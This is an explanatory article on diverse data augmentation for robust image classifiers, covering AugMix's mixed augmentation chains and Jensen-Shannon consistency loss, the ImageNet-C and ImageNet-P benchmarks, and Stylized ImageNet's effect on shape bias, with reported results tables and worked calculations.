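# Diverse data augmentation for robust vision models: AugMix, DeepAugment and what their gains transfer to

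## What problem are these augmentations meant to solve, and how is success measured?

Data augmentation means training a machine-learning model on altered copies of its training examples that keep their original labels. In image recognition, the alterations were at first mild, such as mirroring a photograph, and were meant to get more out of a limited collection of images. Researchers later used augmentation for a harder problem, keeping a model accurate on images that differ systematically from those in its training set. AugMix (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019), a well-known method of this kind, blends several randomly distorted versions of each training image. Another, DeepAugment, distorts training images by passing them through deliberately damaged neural networks.

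An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list, with a confidence for each label. The classifiers here are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers. Most of the research uses two collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, and researchers usually test on its validation set of 50,000 other images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, and all of its images are only 32 pixels square.

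Training adjusts the network's numbers to make its average error on the training images small. For training images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $f$ is the network and the loss $\ell$ is large when the prediction is far from the label. As Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) point out in *mixup*, this quantity depends on what $f$ does at only $n$ points. A large enough network can make it small by memorising the training images, and nothing in the formula constrains the output anywhere else.

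In practice networks do label new photographs well, provided the photographs come from the same source as the training set. The trouble starts with distribution shift, a systematic difference between the images in training and those the model meets later. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, gave a mundane reason to expect it. ImageNet's photographs come from sharing sites such as Flickr, and people tend to upload their good shots, so blurred pictures are rare in training. Images from a robot's camera go through no such selection. When the researchers blurred the validation images as a badly focused lens would, the top-5 accuracy of VGG-16, a standard network of the time, fell from 90.9% to 61.0%. (Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose true label is among the network's five highest-scoring guesses.)

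Such images often remain recognisable. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) showed people distorted images for a fifth of a second each and tested three networks with ordinary ImageNet training on the same images. People and networks did about equally well on simple colour changes. People did better on the other distortions, including noise, blur and rotation, by margins that ranged from small to large. Under strong noise, one of the networks, ResNet-152, labelled almost every image a bottle.

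### Ordinary augmentation

The standard augmentation is to flip and crop the training images. For CIFAR-10, researchers pad each image by four pixels on every side, crop a random 32-by-32 window and mirror the result half the time. DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, found that this reduced the test error of ResNet-18, a small network, from 10.6% to 4.7%. Flips and crops are now so routine that the "standard" baseline in robustness papers normally includes them.

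Three later techniques go further:

- Cutout blanks out a randomly placed square of the image and leaves the label alone.
- Mixup takes a weighted average of two whole images, pixel by pixel, and averages their labels with the same weights, so that an even blend of a dog and a cat has the label "half dog, half cat".
- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and divides the label according to area.

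Mixup and CutMix are augmentations in a slightly broader sense, since they change the labels as well as the images. Both methods, like Cutout, improve accuracy on ordinary test images. In *CutMix*, Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50, the mid-sized network on which most robustness methods were compared. Its ImageNet accuracy was 76.3% without any of the three methods, 77.1% with Cutout, 77.4% with Mixup and 78.6% with CutMix.

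### Training on one corruption at a time

A corruption is a low-level degradation, such as noise, blur, fog or compression, that leaves the content of an image recognisable. If blur causes errors, the obvious remedy is to put blurred images into the training set. Vasiljevic and colleagues tried this by briefly retraining VGG-16 on different mixtures of sharp and blurred images. These are some of their top-5 accuracies, in percent:

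| Images used in retraining | Sharp | Heavy defocus | Camera shake | Horizontal motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 90.9 | 61.0 | 69.0 | 83.3 |
| Sharp and four strengths of defocus | 90.6 | 87.0 | 80.8 | 80.7 |
| Heavy defocus only | 16.1 | 88.4 | 60.5 | 28.0 |
| Sharp and camera shake | 90.6 | 82.4 | 88.8 | 88.5 |

The results of this study are more mixed than later papers suggest when they cite it, as they often do, as evidence that training on some blurs fails to protect against others. Defocus training helped considerably with camera shake but slightly worsened performance on horizontal motion blur, probably because defocus smears an image equally in all directions and motion smears it along one line. Camera-shake training helped with everything, which may be due to the variety of its blurs, which followed 10,000 different random paths. The worst result came from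 training on heavy defocus alone, which left the network almost useless on sharp photographs. Vasiljevic and colleagues concluded that a diverse set of blurs was the right choice unless one knows in advance which blur to expect.

Geirhos and colleagues found a much starker failure when they trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch to sort images into 16 everyday categories, where guessing gives 6.25% accuracy. A network trained only on images with one distortion beat human observers on that distortion. To people, salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, looks much like uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. But a network trained on either one scored near chance on the other.

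Training on more distortions did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on eight distortions, holding out either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise. These networks reached high accuracy on all eight but only 11–14% on the held-out noise, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on that noise. Nobody can train on every possible distortion, so a method that only works on the distortions used in training has limited value.

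This is the usual argument for diversity, though the experiment also shows that a longer list of distortions is not enough. Each training image in that experiment had one distortion from a fixed set. Hendrycks and colleagues interpreted the result as the network memorising fixed distortions, and designed AugMix to produce combinations too varied to memorise.

Training on a single corruption can protect against others, but the effect depends on the corruption's strength and on keeping clean images in the mix. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) retrained a ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise (random offsets drawn from a bell curve) on half the images in each batch, and tuned the strength of the noise. At the best setting, accuracy on blur, weather and digital corruptions rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, while accuracy on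 ordinary images fell slightly, from 76.1% to 75.9%. They noted that the earlier study had used far stronger noise.

### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

Comparing such results was hard while every group chose its own distortions. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, supplied a common test, ImageNet-C. It consists of the ImageNet validation images under 15 corruptions:

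- noise: Gaussian, shot (the graininess that comes from light arriving in discrete particles) and impulse (a colour version of salt-and-pepper);
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five severities, from barely noticeable to extreme, which makes 75 versions of every image. CIFAR-10-C is built the same way from the CIFAR-10 test images.

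The benchmark is meant to measure performance on unfamiliar corruptions, so models may not train on its 15 test corruptions. For tuning, Hendrycks and Dietterich provide four extra corruptions, one per category (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation). A careful reading of this rule also excludes augmentations that overlap with the test corruptions, so Hendrycks and colleagues removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout from AugMix's set of operations.

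Even when training excludes the test corruptions by name, its augmentations may still resemble them. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, observe that overlaying shifted copies of an image looks much like motion blur. They built a second test, ImageNet-C-bar, from corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. Excluding test corruptions is even harder for networks trained on images scraped from the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found images resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions in LAION-400M, a web-scale training dataset.

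Some corruptions are harder than others: fog often hides an object, while a change of brightness rarely does. To put them on one scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. Write $E^f_{s,c}$ for the error rate of network $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

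Suppose a network's error rates on fog are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, which add up to 3.0, and AlexNet's add up to 4.0. The network's corruption error for fog is 3.0/4.0, or 75%. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this figure over the 15 corruptions:

$$\mathrm{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \mathrm{CE}^f_c.$$

Lower scores are better. Because errors are divided by AlexNet's, AlexNet itself scores 100, and a worse network can score above 100. On CIFAR-10-C, researchers usually skip this division and report the plain average error.

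An mCE is easy to misread as an error rate. Hendrycks and Dietterich give ResNet-50 an mCE of 76.7, but the ordinary ResNet-50 that Rusak and colleagues tested had an error rate of about 61% on ImageNet-C (39.2% accuracy). The baseline mCE also varies between papers. The AugMix paper reports 80.6 for an ordinary ResNet-50, although the model's error on clean images is 23.9% in both that paper and Hendrycks and Dietterich's. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) list 76.7 for ordinary training and 66.5 for the same architecture under a modern recipe with stronger augmentation and optimisation. AugMix scores 68.4 in its own paper and 72.8 in theirs, so its gain over the ordinary baseline is 12.2 points in the first and 3.9 in the second. Comparing methods within a table is therefore safer than comparing them across papers.

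mCE also rewards a network for being accurate in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore compute a relative mCE as well, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing and so measures how far accuracy falls under corruption. ResNet-50 scores 105.0 on it, slightly worse than AlexNet. The progress from AlexNet to ResNet produced better classifiers but, by this measure, almost no extra robustness. Some architectures that built on ResNet did improve, such as ResNeXt-50, which scores 88.6. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) later addressed the same problem by proposing effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted images beyond what clean accuracy predicts.

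Clean and corrupted accuracy can also move in opposite directions. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the older augmentations on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C, averaging over four architectures:

| Training | Clean error (%) | CIFAR-10-C error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4 | 29.0 |
| Cutout | 4.9 | 30.2 |
| CutMix | 5.0 | 30.3 |
| Mixup | 5.2 | 23.5 |

All three techniques lowered clean error a little. Only Mixup, which lowered it least, helped with corruptions.

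### ImageNet-P and the flip rate

Hendrycks and Dietterich released a companion test, ImageNet-P, which measures how stable a model's predictions are under small changes to an image. It uses ten perturbations to turn each validation image into sequences of more than 30 frames. In one sequence the image slides sideways a pixel at a time, and in another it slowly brightens. The flip probability is the chance that the network's top label changes from one frame to the next. For noise sequences, whose frames have no natural order, each frame is instead compared with the clean first frame. Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability gives the flip rate, and averaging over the ten perturbations gives the mean flip rate, where lower is again better.

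ResNet-18's prediction changed between adjacent frames 15.6% of the time when the frames differed only by a slight rescaling. This percentage, the flip rate, is useful only alongside an accuracy figure, because a network that gave every frame the same wrong label would get the best possible score, zero.

### Synthetic and natural shifts

ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P are synthetic shifts, made by altering existing test images with software. Taori and colleagues contrast these with natural shifts, which use only unmodified images. Their examples include ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects, is also natural in this sense because its image files are unaltered.

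Synthetic shifts are convenient because they have exact definitions, apply to any image, and let a researcher vary the severity while holding everything else fixed. A natural shift has no exact definition and may change lighting, composition and the objects themselves all at once, but it is closer to what a deployed classifier encounters.

Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to synthetic shifts was at best a weak predictor of robustness to the natural shifts then available. A lower mCE is therefore hard to interpret without further tests, since it is direct evidence about only 15 corruptions. The practical case for diverse augmentation also depends on whether gains on one test carry over to others, such as unfamiliar corruptions or unaltered photographs from a different camera or country.

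## How does AugMix work?

AugMix combines a procedure for distorting training images with an extra penalty in the training loss. The procedure, which Hendrycks and colleagues call AugmentAndMix, layers simple operations such as rotation and shearing, with enough randomness that the same distorted image almost never appears twice in training. The penalty, a consistency loss, grows when the network gives different predictions for different versions of one image. Some later comparisons use the procedure without the penalty and still call it AugMix, which is one reason its published scores differ.

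### Making an augmented image

The starting point is a training image that has already gone through the usual random crop and flip. AugmentAndMix then takes three steps:

1. Put three copies of the image through separate chains of operations. Pick each chain's length (one, two or three operations) and the operations themselves at random.
2. Draw three random weights that add up to 1, and use them to average the three distorted copies pixel by pixel.
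3. Draw a random number $m$ between 0 and 1, and blend the original image back in with weight $m$. The average from step 2 has the remaining weight, $1-m$.

If $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are the chains and $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ their weights, the result is

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x_{\text{orig}} + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\, c_i(x_{\text{orig}}).$$

The three weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which divides a whole into random shares, and $m$ comes from a Beta distribution, which does the same for two shares. Both have a parameter $\alpha$. Its default value of 1 makes every division equally likely, so $m$ is uniform between 0 and 1. A smaller $\alpha$ makes lopsided divisions more common.

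Take one pixel with a brightness of 100, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Suppose the three chains turn it into 140, 60 and 200, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average is

$$0.5 \times 140 + 0.3 \times 60 + 0.2 \times 200 = 128.$$

If $m$ is 0.4, the final value is

$$0.4 \times 100 + 0.6 \times 128 = 116.8.$$

The third chain alone would have doubled the pixel's brightness, but its share of the blend is only $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$, and the pixel ends up 16.8 levels brighter than it was originally.

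### The operations

Hendrycks and colleagues took their operations from AutoAugment, an earlier method that searches for the combination of augmentations with the best accuracy on held-out images. They kept nine:

- rotation;
- horizontal and vertical shearing, which slant the image;
- horizontal and vertical translation, which slide it;
- posterising, which reduces the number of brightness levels in each colour channel;
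- solarising, which inverts all pixels brighter than some threshold;
- autocontrast, which stretches the image's brightness values over the full range;
- equalising, which spreads the values so that all levels are about equally common.

The code that Google (2019) released limits the strength of these operations with a single number, which can go up to 10 and is 3 by default. Each time an operation runs, it draws its strength at random below that limit. At the default, most of the individual distortions are mild. Rotations stay under 9 degrees, translations move the image by at most a tenth of its width, and solarising affects only pixels brighter than about 180. Autocontrast and equalising have no strength setting.

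Hendrycks and colleagues left out AutoAugment's contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout operations and used no noise or blur, to keep the training augmentations separate from ImageNet-C's corruptions. Some overlap remains because autocontrast and equalising also change an image's contrast.

Users can also accidentally undo AugMix's exclusion of operations that overlap with ImageNet-C. The version in torchvision, PyTorch's image library, has an option to use all operations, including brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness, and this option is on by default in both the original and newer interfaces. Matthew Leavitt, who wrote another version for the company MosaicML, made the same choice but warned users that ImageNet-C then no longer tests unfamiliar corruptions. An ImageNet-C score from a model trained with these defaults therefore comes from a different test than the one in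 the AugMix paper.

### Why mix several short chains?

Making a chain longer adds variety, but it also accumulates damage, because each operation works on the output of the one before. A translation pushes part of the object out of the frame, and a shear then pushes out more. Equalising an image creates more bright pixels, and solarising inverts them. Hendrycks and colleagues show an example in which successive operations leave an image unrealistic and far from the original. At some point the object becomes unrecognisable, and the network is trained on a label that is no longer correct.

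AugMix gets its variety from several short chains of image operations. With the default settings, the original image contributes half of the final blend on average, and each of the three chains contributes a sixth. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so every pixel stays between the lowest and highest of its values in the four source images. If one chain badly distorts the image, the distortion usually appears as a faint overlay on a recognisable picture.

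This makes ruined images rarer but still possible. The original image's weight falls below 0.1 in one blend out of ten, and one bad chain can then dominate the result. Limiting each chain to three operations reduces the damage in those cases.

Even with this limit, nine operations give 9 chains of length one, 81 of length two and 729 of length three, or 819 in all. Three chains can combine in about 549 million ways, before counting the random strengths and weights. Geirhos and colleagues trained their networks on only eight distortions, with one per image.

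### The consistency loss

During training, the computer runs AugmentAndMix twice on each image and passes three pictures through the network: the original and the two augmented versions. The network returns a list of class probabilities for each. If these are $p_{\text{orig}}$, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the true label is $y$, the loss for this image is

$$\ell(p_{\text{orig}}, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};\,p_1;\,p_2).$$

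Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which equals minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three predictions disagree, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

The label appears only in the loss term for the original image. In the full method, the augmented images affect training only through the consistency loss, which penalizes disagreement between predictions. Ordinary augmentation instead trains the network to give an altered image its label with full confidence. If the network assigns the original a 70% probability of being a dog and 30% of being a wolf, the consistency loss is smallest when the augmented versions get the same 70–30 split.

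To compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence, first average the three predictions:

$$M = \tfrac{1}{3}(p_{\text{orig}} + p_1 + p_2).$$

Then measure how far each prediction is from this average, and take the mean of the three distances:

$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{orig}}\,\|\,M) + \mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,M) + \mathrm{KL}(p_2\,\|\,M)\big).$$

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which sums over the classes $k$:

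$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,M) = \sum_k p(k)\,\ln\frac{p(k)}{M(k)}.$$

It is zero when $p$ and $M$ are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose there are two classes, dog and cat, and the picture shows a dog. The network predicts (0.9, 0.1) for the original and (0.6, 0.4) and (0.75, 0.25) for the augmented versions. The average $M$ is (0.75, 0.25), and the three distances are

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{orig}}\,\|\,M) = 0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.75} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.25} \approx 0.072,$$

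$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,M) = 0.6\ln\tfrac{0.6}{0.75} + 0.4\ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.25} \approx 0.054,$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_2\,\|\,M) = 0.$$

Their mean is about 0.042 nats, a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

The loss multiplies this small value by a weight, $\lambda$. Wightman (2020), who adapted the loss from the official ImageNet code for another software library, sets $\lambda$ to 12, and *How to augment your ViTs?* (Umakantha, Golestaneh and colleagues, 2021) also gives 12 as AugMix's value. The weighted penalty in the example is then about 0.51, while the cross-entropy on the original is only $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$. Most of the loss therefore comes from disagreement among the three predictions, even though they all favour the right class. Later work has tended to keep this weight. *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (2025), for instance,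 learns the strength of AugMix's operations during training but keeps 12 as the default weight.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence can also be interpreted as an amount of information. Suppose someone picks one of the three predictions at random, draws a class from its probabilities, and shows a second person only that class. The divergence is the average amount the second person learns about which prediction the class came from. When the three predictions are identical, the second person learns nothing and the divergence is zero.

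The Jensen-Shannon divergence has a maximum, whereas the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two predictions can grow without limit. Hendrycks and colleagues give the logarithm of the number of classes as an upper bound, which is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ for ImageNet. The bound is tighter with three predictions. Each prediction makes up a third of the average, so $p(k)$ can never be more than three times $M(k)$, and no Kullback-Leibler term can exceed $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. The divergence reaches this value when the network is certain of a different class for each version. At a weight of 12, the penalty for one image is therefore at most about 13, which limits the harm a badly ruined augmentation can do.

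A network trained only to minimise disagreement could succeed by giving every image the same prediction, which would be useless. The cross-entropy loss on the original image prevents this.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that comparing the original image with only one augmented version worked less well than comparing it with two, and that adding a third brought only a marginal gain.

### What does each part contribute?

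Hendrycks and colleagues tested the parts separately on a Wide ResNet, a type of convolutional network. The table shows its percentage error rates on CIFAR-10-C and on CIFAR-100-C, the equivalent test with 100 classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9 | 53.3 |
| One random chain per image | 17.0 | 43.6 |
| One random chain, with consistency loss | 14.7 | 40.8 |
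| Mixed chains, no consistency loss | 13.1 | 39.8 |
| Mixed chains and consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2 | 35.9 |

More than half of the improvement comes from the random chains alone. On CIFAR-10-C, they account for 9.9 points of the 15.7-point drop in error, mixing for another 3.9, and the consistency loss for the remaining 1.9. Random chains also did much better than AutoAugment's carefully tuned policy, which had an error of 23.9% on the same network after the researchers removed the overlapping operations. On CIFAR-100-C, mixing and the consistency loss reduce error by about the same amount, 3.8 and 3.9 points.

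The best replication of the benefit of mixing is only partly independent, because it shares an author with the original paper. *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) trained a somewhat larger Wide ResNet with AugMix but without the consistency loss. Its error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 26.4% to 12.4%, close to the 13.1% in the table.

When Hendrycks and colleagues combined AugMix with Mixup, which blends images of different objects, the error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 11.2% to 13.3%. They suggest that some blends may have come to resemble a class other than the one on their label. *Puzzle Mix* (2020) introduces a variant of Mixup that takes account of which parts of each image matter most, and applies it to pairs of AugMix images in place of the consistency loss. On CIFAR-100, this reduced the ordinary test error by 3.95 points and the corruption error by 2.31 points compared with full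 AugMix. It also needs two network evaluations instead of three. Blending different objects can evidently work with AugMix if it is done carefully enough, and it can replace the consistency loss as a way to reduce error further.

The evidence for the consistency loss is weaker on ImageNet. Umakantha and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer of similar size with a range of augmentations, each with and without the loss. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and relates every patch to all the others, while a convolutional network such as ResNet-50 slides small filters across the image. For the transformer, the loss raised ordinary accuracy with every augmentation and often raised accuracy on corrupted images by nearly five points. For ResNet-50, it helped with some augmentations and hurt with others, though AugMix with the loss was still among the best ResNet-50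 results on corrupted images. The comparison is imperfect because the loss triples the number of pictures per training image and required smaller batches.

Leavitt's results give more support for the loss. Without it, AugMix improved a ResNet-50's accuracy on clean ImageNet images by about 0.5 points, while Hendrycks and colleagues gained 1.5 points with the full method. But the two results come from different software and training runs, so the loss may not account for the whole difference.

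### How much does AugMix help with corruptions?

On the CIFAR tests, the gains are large and consistent across networks. Hendrycks and colleagues trained four architectures with the same AugMix settings:

| Architecture | CIFAR-10-C error, standard (%) | CIFAR-10-C error, AugMix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | 30.8 | 15.0 |
| DenseNet | 30.7 | 12.7 |
| Wide ResNet | 26.9 | 11.2 |
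| ResNeXt | 27.5 | 10.9 |
| Mean | 29.0 | 12.5 |

Mixup, the next best method, averages 23.5%. On CIFAR-100-C, AugMix reduces the mean error from 55.6% to 38.3%. (The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures, 28.4% to 12.4% for CIFAR-10-C and 54.3% to 37.8% for CIFAR-100-C, but the means here match the results for the individual networks.) On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix helped with every corruption at every severity.

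ImageNet is harder. The next table compares ResNet-50 models on clean error, mCE and mean flip rate, all of which are better when lower.

| Training | Clean error (%) | mCE | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9 | 80.6 | 57.2 |
| Random chains | 23.6 | 76.1 | 52.2 |
| Patches of uniform noise | 24.5 | 74.3 | 45.3 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 27.2 | 73.3 | 55.0 |
| AutoAugment, overlapping operations removed | 22.8 | 72.7 | 51.7 |
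| AugMix | 22.4 | 68.4 | 37.4 |
| AugMix and Stylized ImageNet | 25.2 | 64.9 | 38.9 |

AugMix has the lowest mCE of any single method, 12.2 points below standard training, and the lowest clean error as well. Adding Stylized ImageNet, which repaints training images in the style of other pictures, lowers the mCE further at some cost in clean accuracy. (The paper's text gives 64.1 for this combination, but the 15 individual corruption errors average 64.9.)

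Random chains help much less on ImageNet than on CIFAR. They improve the mCE by only 4.5 points and do worse than AutoAugment's tuned policy. Variety alone explained most of the gain on CIFAR-10-C, but it is apparently not enough on ImageNet, where mixing and the consistency loss together must account for more of the gain. The paper has no ImageNet experiment that separates their effects. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained AugMix and AutoAugment for 180 epochs, or passes through the training set, twice as many as in the standard schedule they cite. The longer training could explain some of AugMix's advantage over the ordinary baseline.

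The gains also vary by corruption. The largest are on contrast, where AugMix lowers the corruption error from 79 to 58, and motion blur, where the error falls from 84 to 66. The smallest is on brightness, from 65 to 58. The augmentations may resemble the two corruptions with the largest gains. Two of the remaining operations change contrast, and Mintun and colleagues pointed out that overlaid, shifted copies of an image look like motion blur. But resemblance can hardly explain all the gains, since the errors on the three noise corruptions fall by 14 or 15 points even though AugMix adds no noise in training.

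AugMix reduces the flip rate by about 35% and the mCE by about 15%. The larger improvement in flip rate makes sense, because the consistency loss trains the network to give the same prediction to slightly different versions of an image, which is almost exactly what the flip rate measures. Hendrycks and colleagues removed operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, but AugMix still trains with translation and rotation, which are among the ten perturbations in the flip-rate benchmark, ImageNet-P. Without those two, the average flip rate falls from 59.5 to 39.5, about as much as the average over all ten. The model trained on patches of noise does better than AugMix on the two noise perturbations, with flip rates of 32 and 25 against 46 and 41.

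AugMix does not seem to need much tuning. Hendrycks and colleagues varied its settings in separate experiments, starting from a ResNet-50 trained for 90 epochs with $\alpha = 0.5$, and the mCE did not change substantially.

### Why do published AugMix scores differ?

A reader who looks up AugMix's mCE for ResNet-50 will find several numbers. Three of them are 68.4, 65.3 and 71.0, and each belongs with a different baseline:

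| Source | How AugMix was trained | Ordinary ResNet-50 | AugMix | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix paper | From scratch, with consistency loss | 80.6 | 68.4 | 12.2 |
| Released model | 180 epochs, official PyTorch code | 76.7 | 65.3 | 11.4 |
| PixMix paper | From a pretrained network, no consistency loss | 78.2 | 71.0 | 7.2 |

The 65.3 figure comes from a model that Hendrycks and colleagues released with their code. They describe the code as a PyTorch re-implementation, which suggests that the paper's experiments used different software. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) lists 65.3 for AugMix beside a baseline of 76.7. This baseline is 3.9 points lower than in the original paper, and the AugMix result is 3.1 points lower. So most of the difference between 68.4 and 65.3 has little to do with AugMix itself, and the improvement over the baseline is nearly the same in both papers.

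It is less clear why the two ordinary baseline networks differ, since their clean errors are equal. Their errors on noise are also almost identical, but their corruption errors on fog are 75 and 66. Differences in training or in how the test images were processed could cause this gap without changing the clean error.

The 71.0 comes from a modified version of AugMix. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues left out the consistency loss, which they say needs at least three times the memory per batch, to compare AugMix fairly with less demanding augmentations. They also started from a network that had already been trained normally and continued for 90 epochs, whereas the original experiments trained from scratch. The improvement is 7.2 points, about five less than in the original paper. Because they made both changes at once, we can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from the missing loss.

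## How does DeepAugment use neural networks to distort images?

AugMix distorts images with a short list of pixel operations. DeepAugment instead passes each image through a neural network that outputs another image, and randomly damages the network so that the output is distorted. Before DeepAugment, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) had used a neural network to alter training images in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They created Stylized ImageNet, in which every ImageNet photograph takes on the style of a painting, to test whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) classify objects mainly by texture and whether different training images could change that.

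### Style transfer and Stylized ImageNet

Style transfer redraws one picture in the style of another, such as a photograph of a lemur in the colours and brushwork of a painting. Stylized ImageNet uses a fast version called AdaIN. AdaIN works on a network's feature maps, which are grids of numbers recording how strongly each filter responds at each position in the image. The average and spread of a feature map carry much more information about colours, strokes and repeated patterns than about where things are. AdaIN therefore gives each of the photograph's feature maps the average and spread of the painting's.

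Suppose a feature map has the value $a$ at some position in the photograph. If the map's mean and standard deviation are $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ over the photograph, and $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ over the painting, the new value is

$$a' = \sigma_s\,\frac{a-\mu_p}{\sigma_p} + \mu_s.$$

A value two standard deviations above the photograph's average ends up two standard deviations above the painting's average. Strong responses stay in the same places, so the object's outline usually remains while its surface changes. Another network then converts the altered feature maps back into an image.

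Geirhos and colleagues did this once for every ImageNet image, each time picking a painting at random from a collection of 79,434 and keeping the image's original label. A lemur can then have the texture of any painting, so texture no longer helps to predict the class.

They checked this with BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can only use small patches of an image and cannot relate distant parts to one another. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet but only 10.0% when they trained and tested it on Stylized ImageNet. The full ResNet-50 scored 92.9% and 79.0%. Tiny patches are enough to classify most ordinary ImageNet photographs, but rarely enough once the textures are random.

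### The cue-conflict experiment

The BagNet result shows that a network could classify ImageNet largely by texture. To test whether ordinary networks do this, Geirhos and colleagues used a slower style-transfer method to make images with the shape of one object and the texture of another. Given a cat with elephant skin, an ordinary ResNet-50 gives "Indian elephant" as its top answer, with 63.9% confidence.

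They showed ten people and four networks 1,280 such images from 16 everyday categories. The table gives the share of shape matches among answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| | Shape (%) | Texture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

Shape bias is the share of shape answers. Training ResNet-50 on Stylized ImageNet raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%, so the preference for texture is not built into the architecture.

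Geirhos and colleagues argued that this preference also makes networks fragile. Noise, rain and snow easily disturb an object's texture but leave its shape relatively stable, so a network that relies on shape should cope better with them. Their results on ImageNet-C, all for ResNet-50, support this only in part:

| Training images | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 76.7 |
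| Stylized only | 60.2 | 77.3 |
| Ordinary and stylized | 74.6 | 69.3 |
| Ordinary and stylized, then ordinary only | 76.7 | 73.8 |

The network trained only on stylized images had a strong shape bias but a slightly worse mCE than the network trained on ordinary photographs. It did better on noise and worse on most kinds of blur, and its low clean accuracy raised its error on every corruption. Training on both stylized images and ordinary photographs worked best, lowering the mCE by 7.4 points. Further training on ordinary photographs restored the clean accuracy but lost more than half of that gain.

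### Does shape bias make networks robust?

Stylizing an image makes its texture useless for classification, but it also adds much variety to the training set. Either effect could explain the lower mCE. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two effects with edge maps, which are black-and-white outlines of the objects in a photograph. Edge maps contain shape and almost no texture, and they don't add the variety of painting styles.

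Each network in the table below is a ResNet-18, a small model, trained on 20 ImageNet classes. The training data always included ordinary photographs, and every network reached about 87% accuracy on clean images. The middle column shows how many of 100 cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, the network classified by shape. The last column shows average accuracy on the ImageNet-C corruptions.

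| Added training images | Shape answers | Accuracy on corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 64.7 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.0 |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 77.6 |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 71.8 |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 79.0 |

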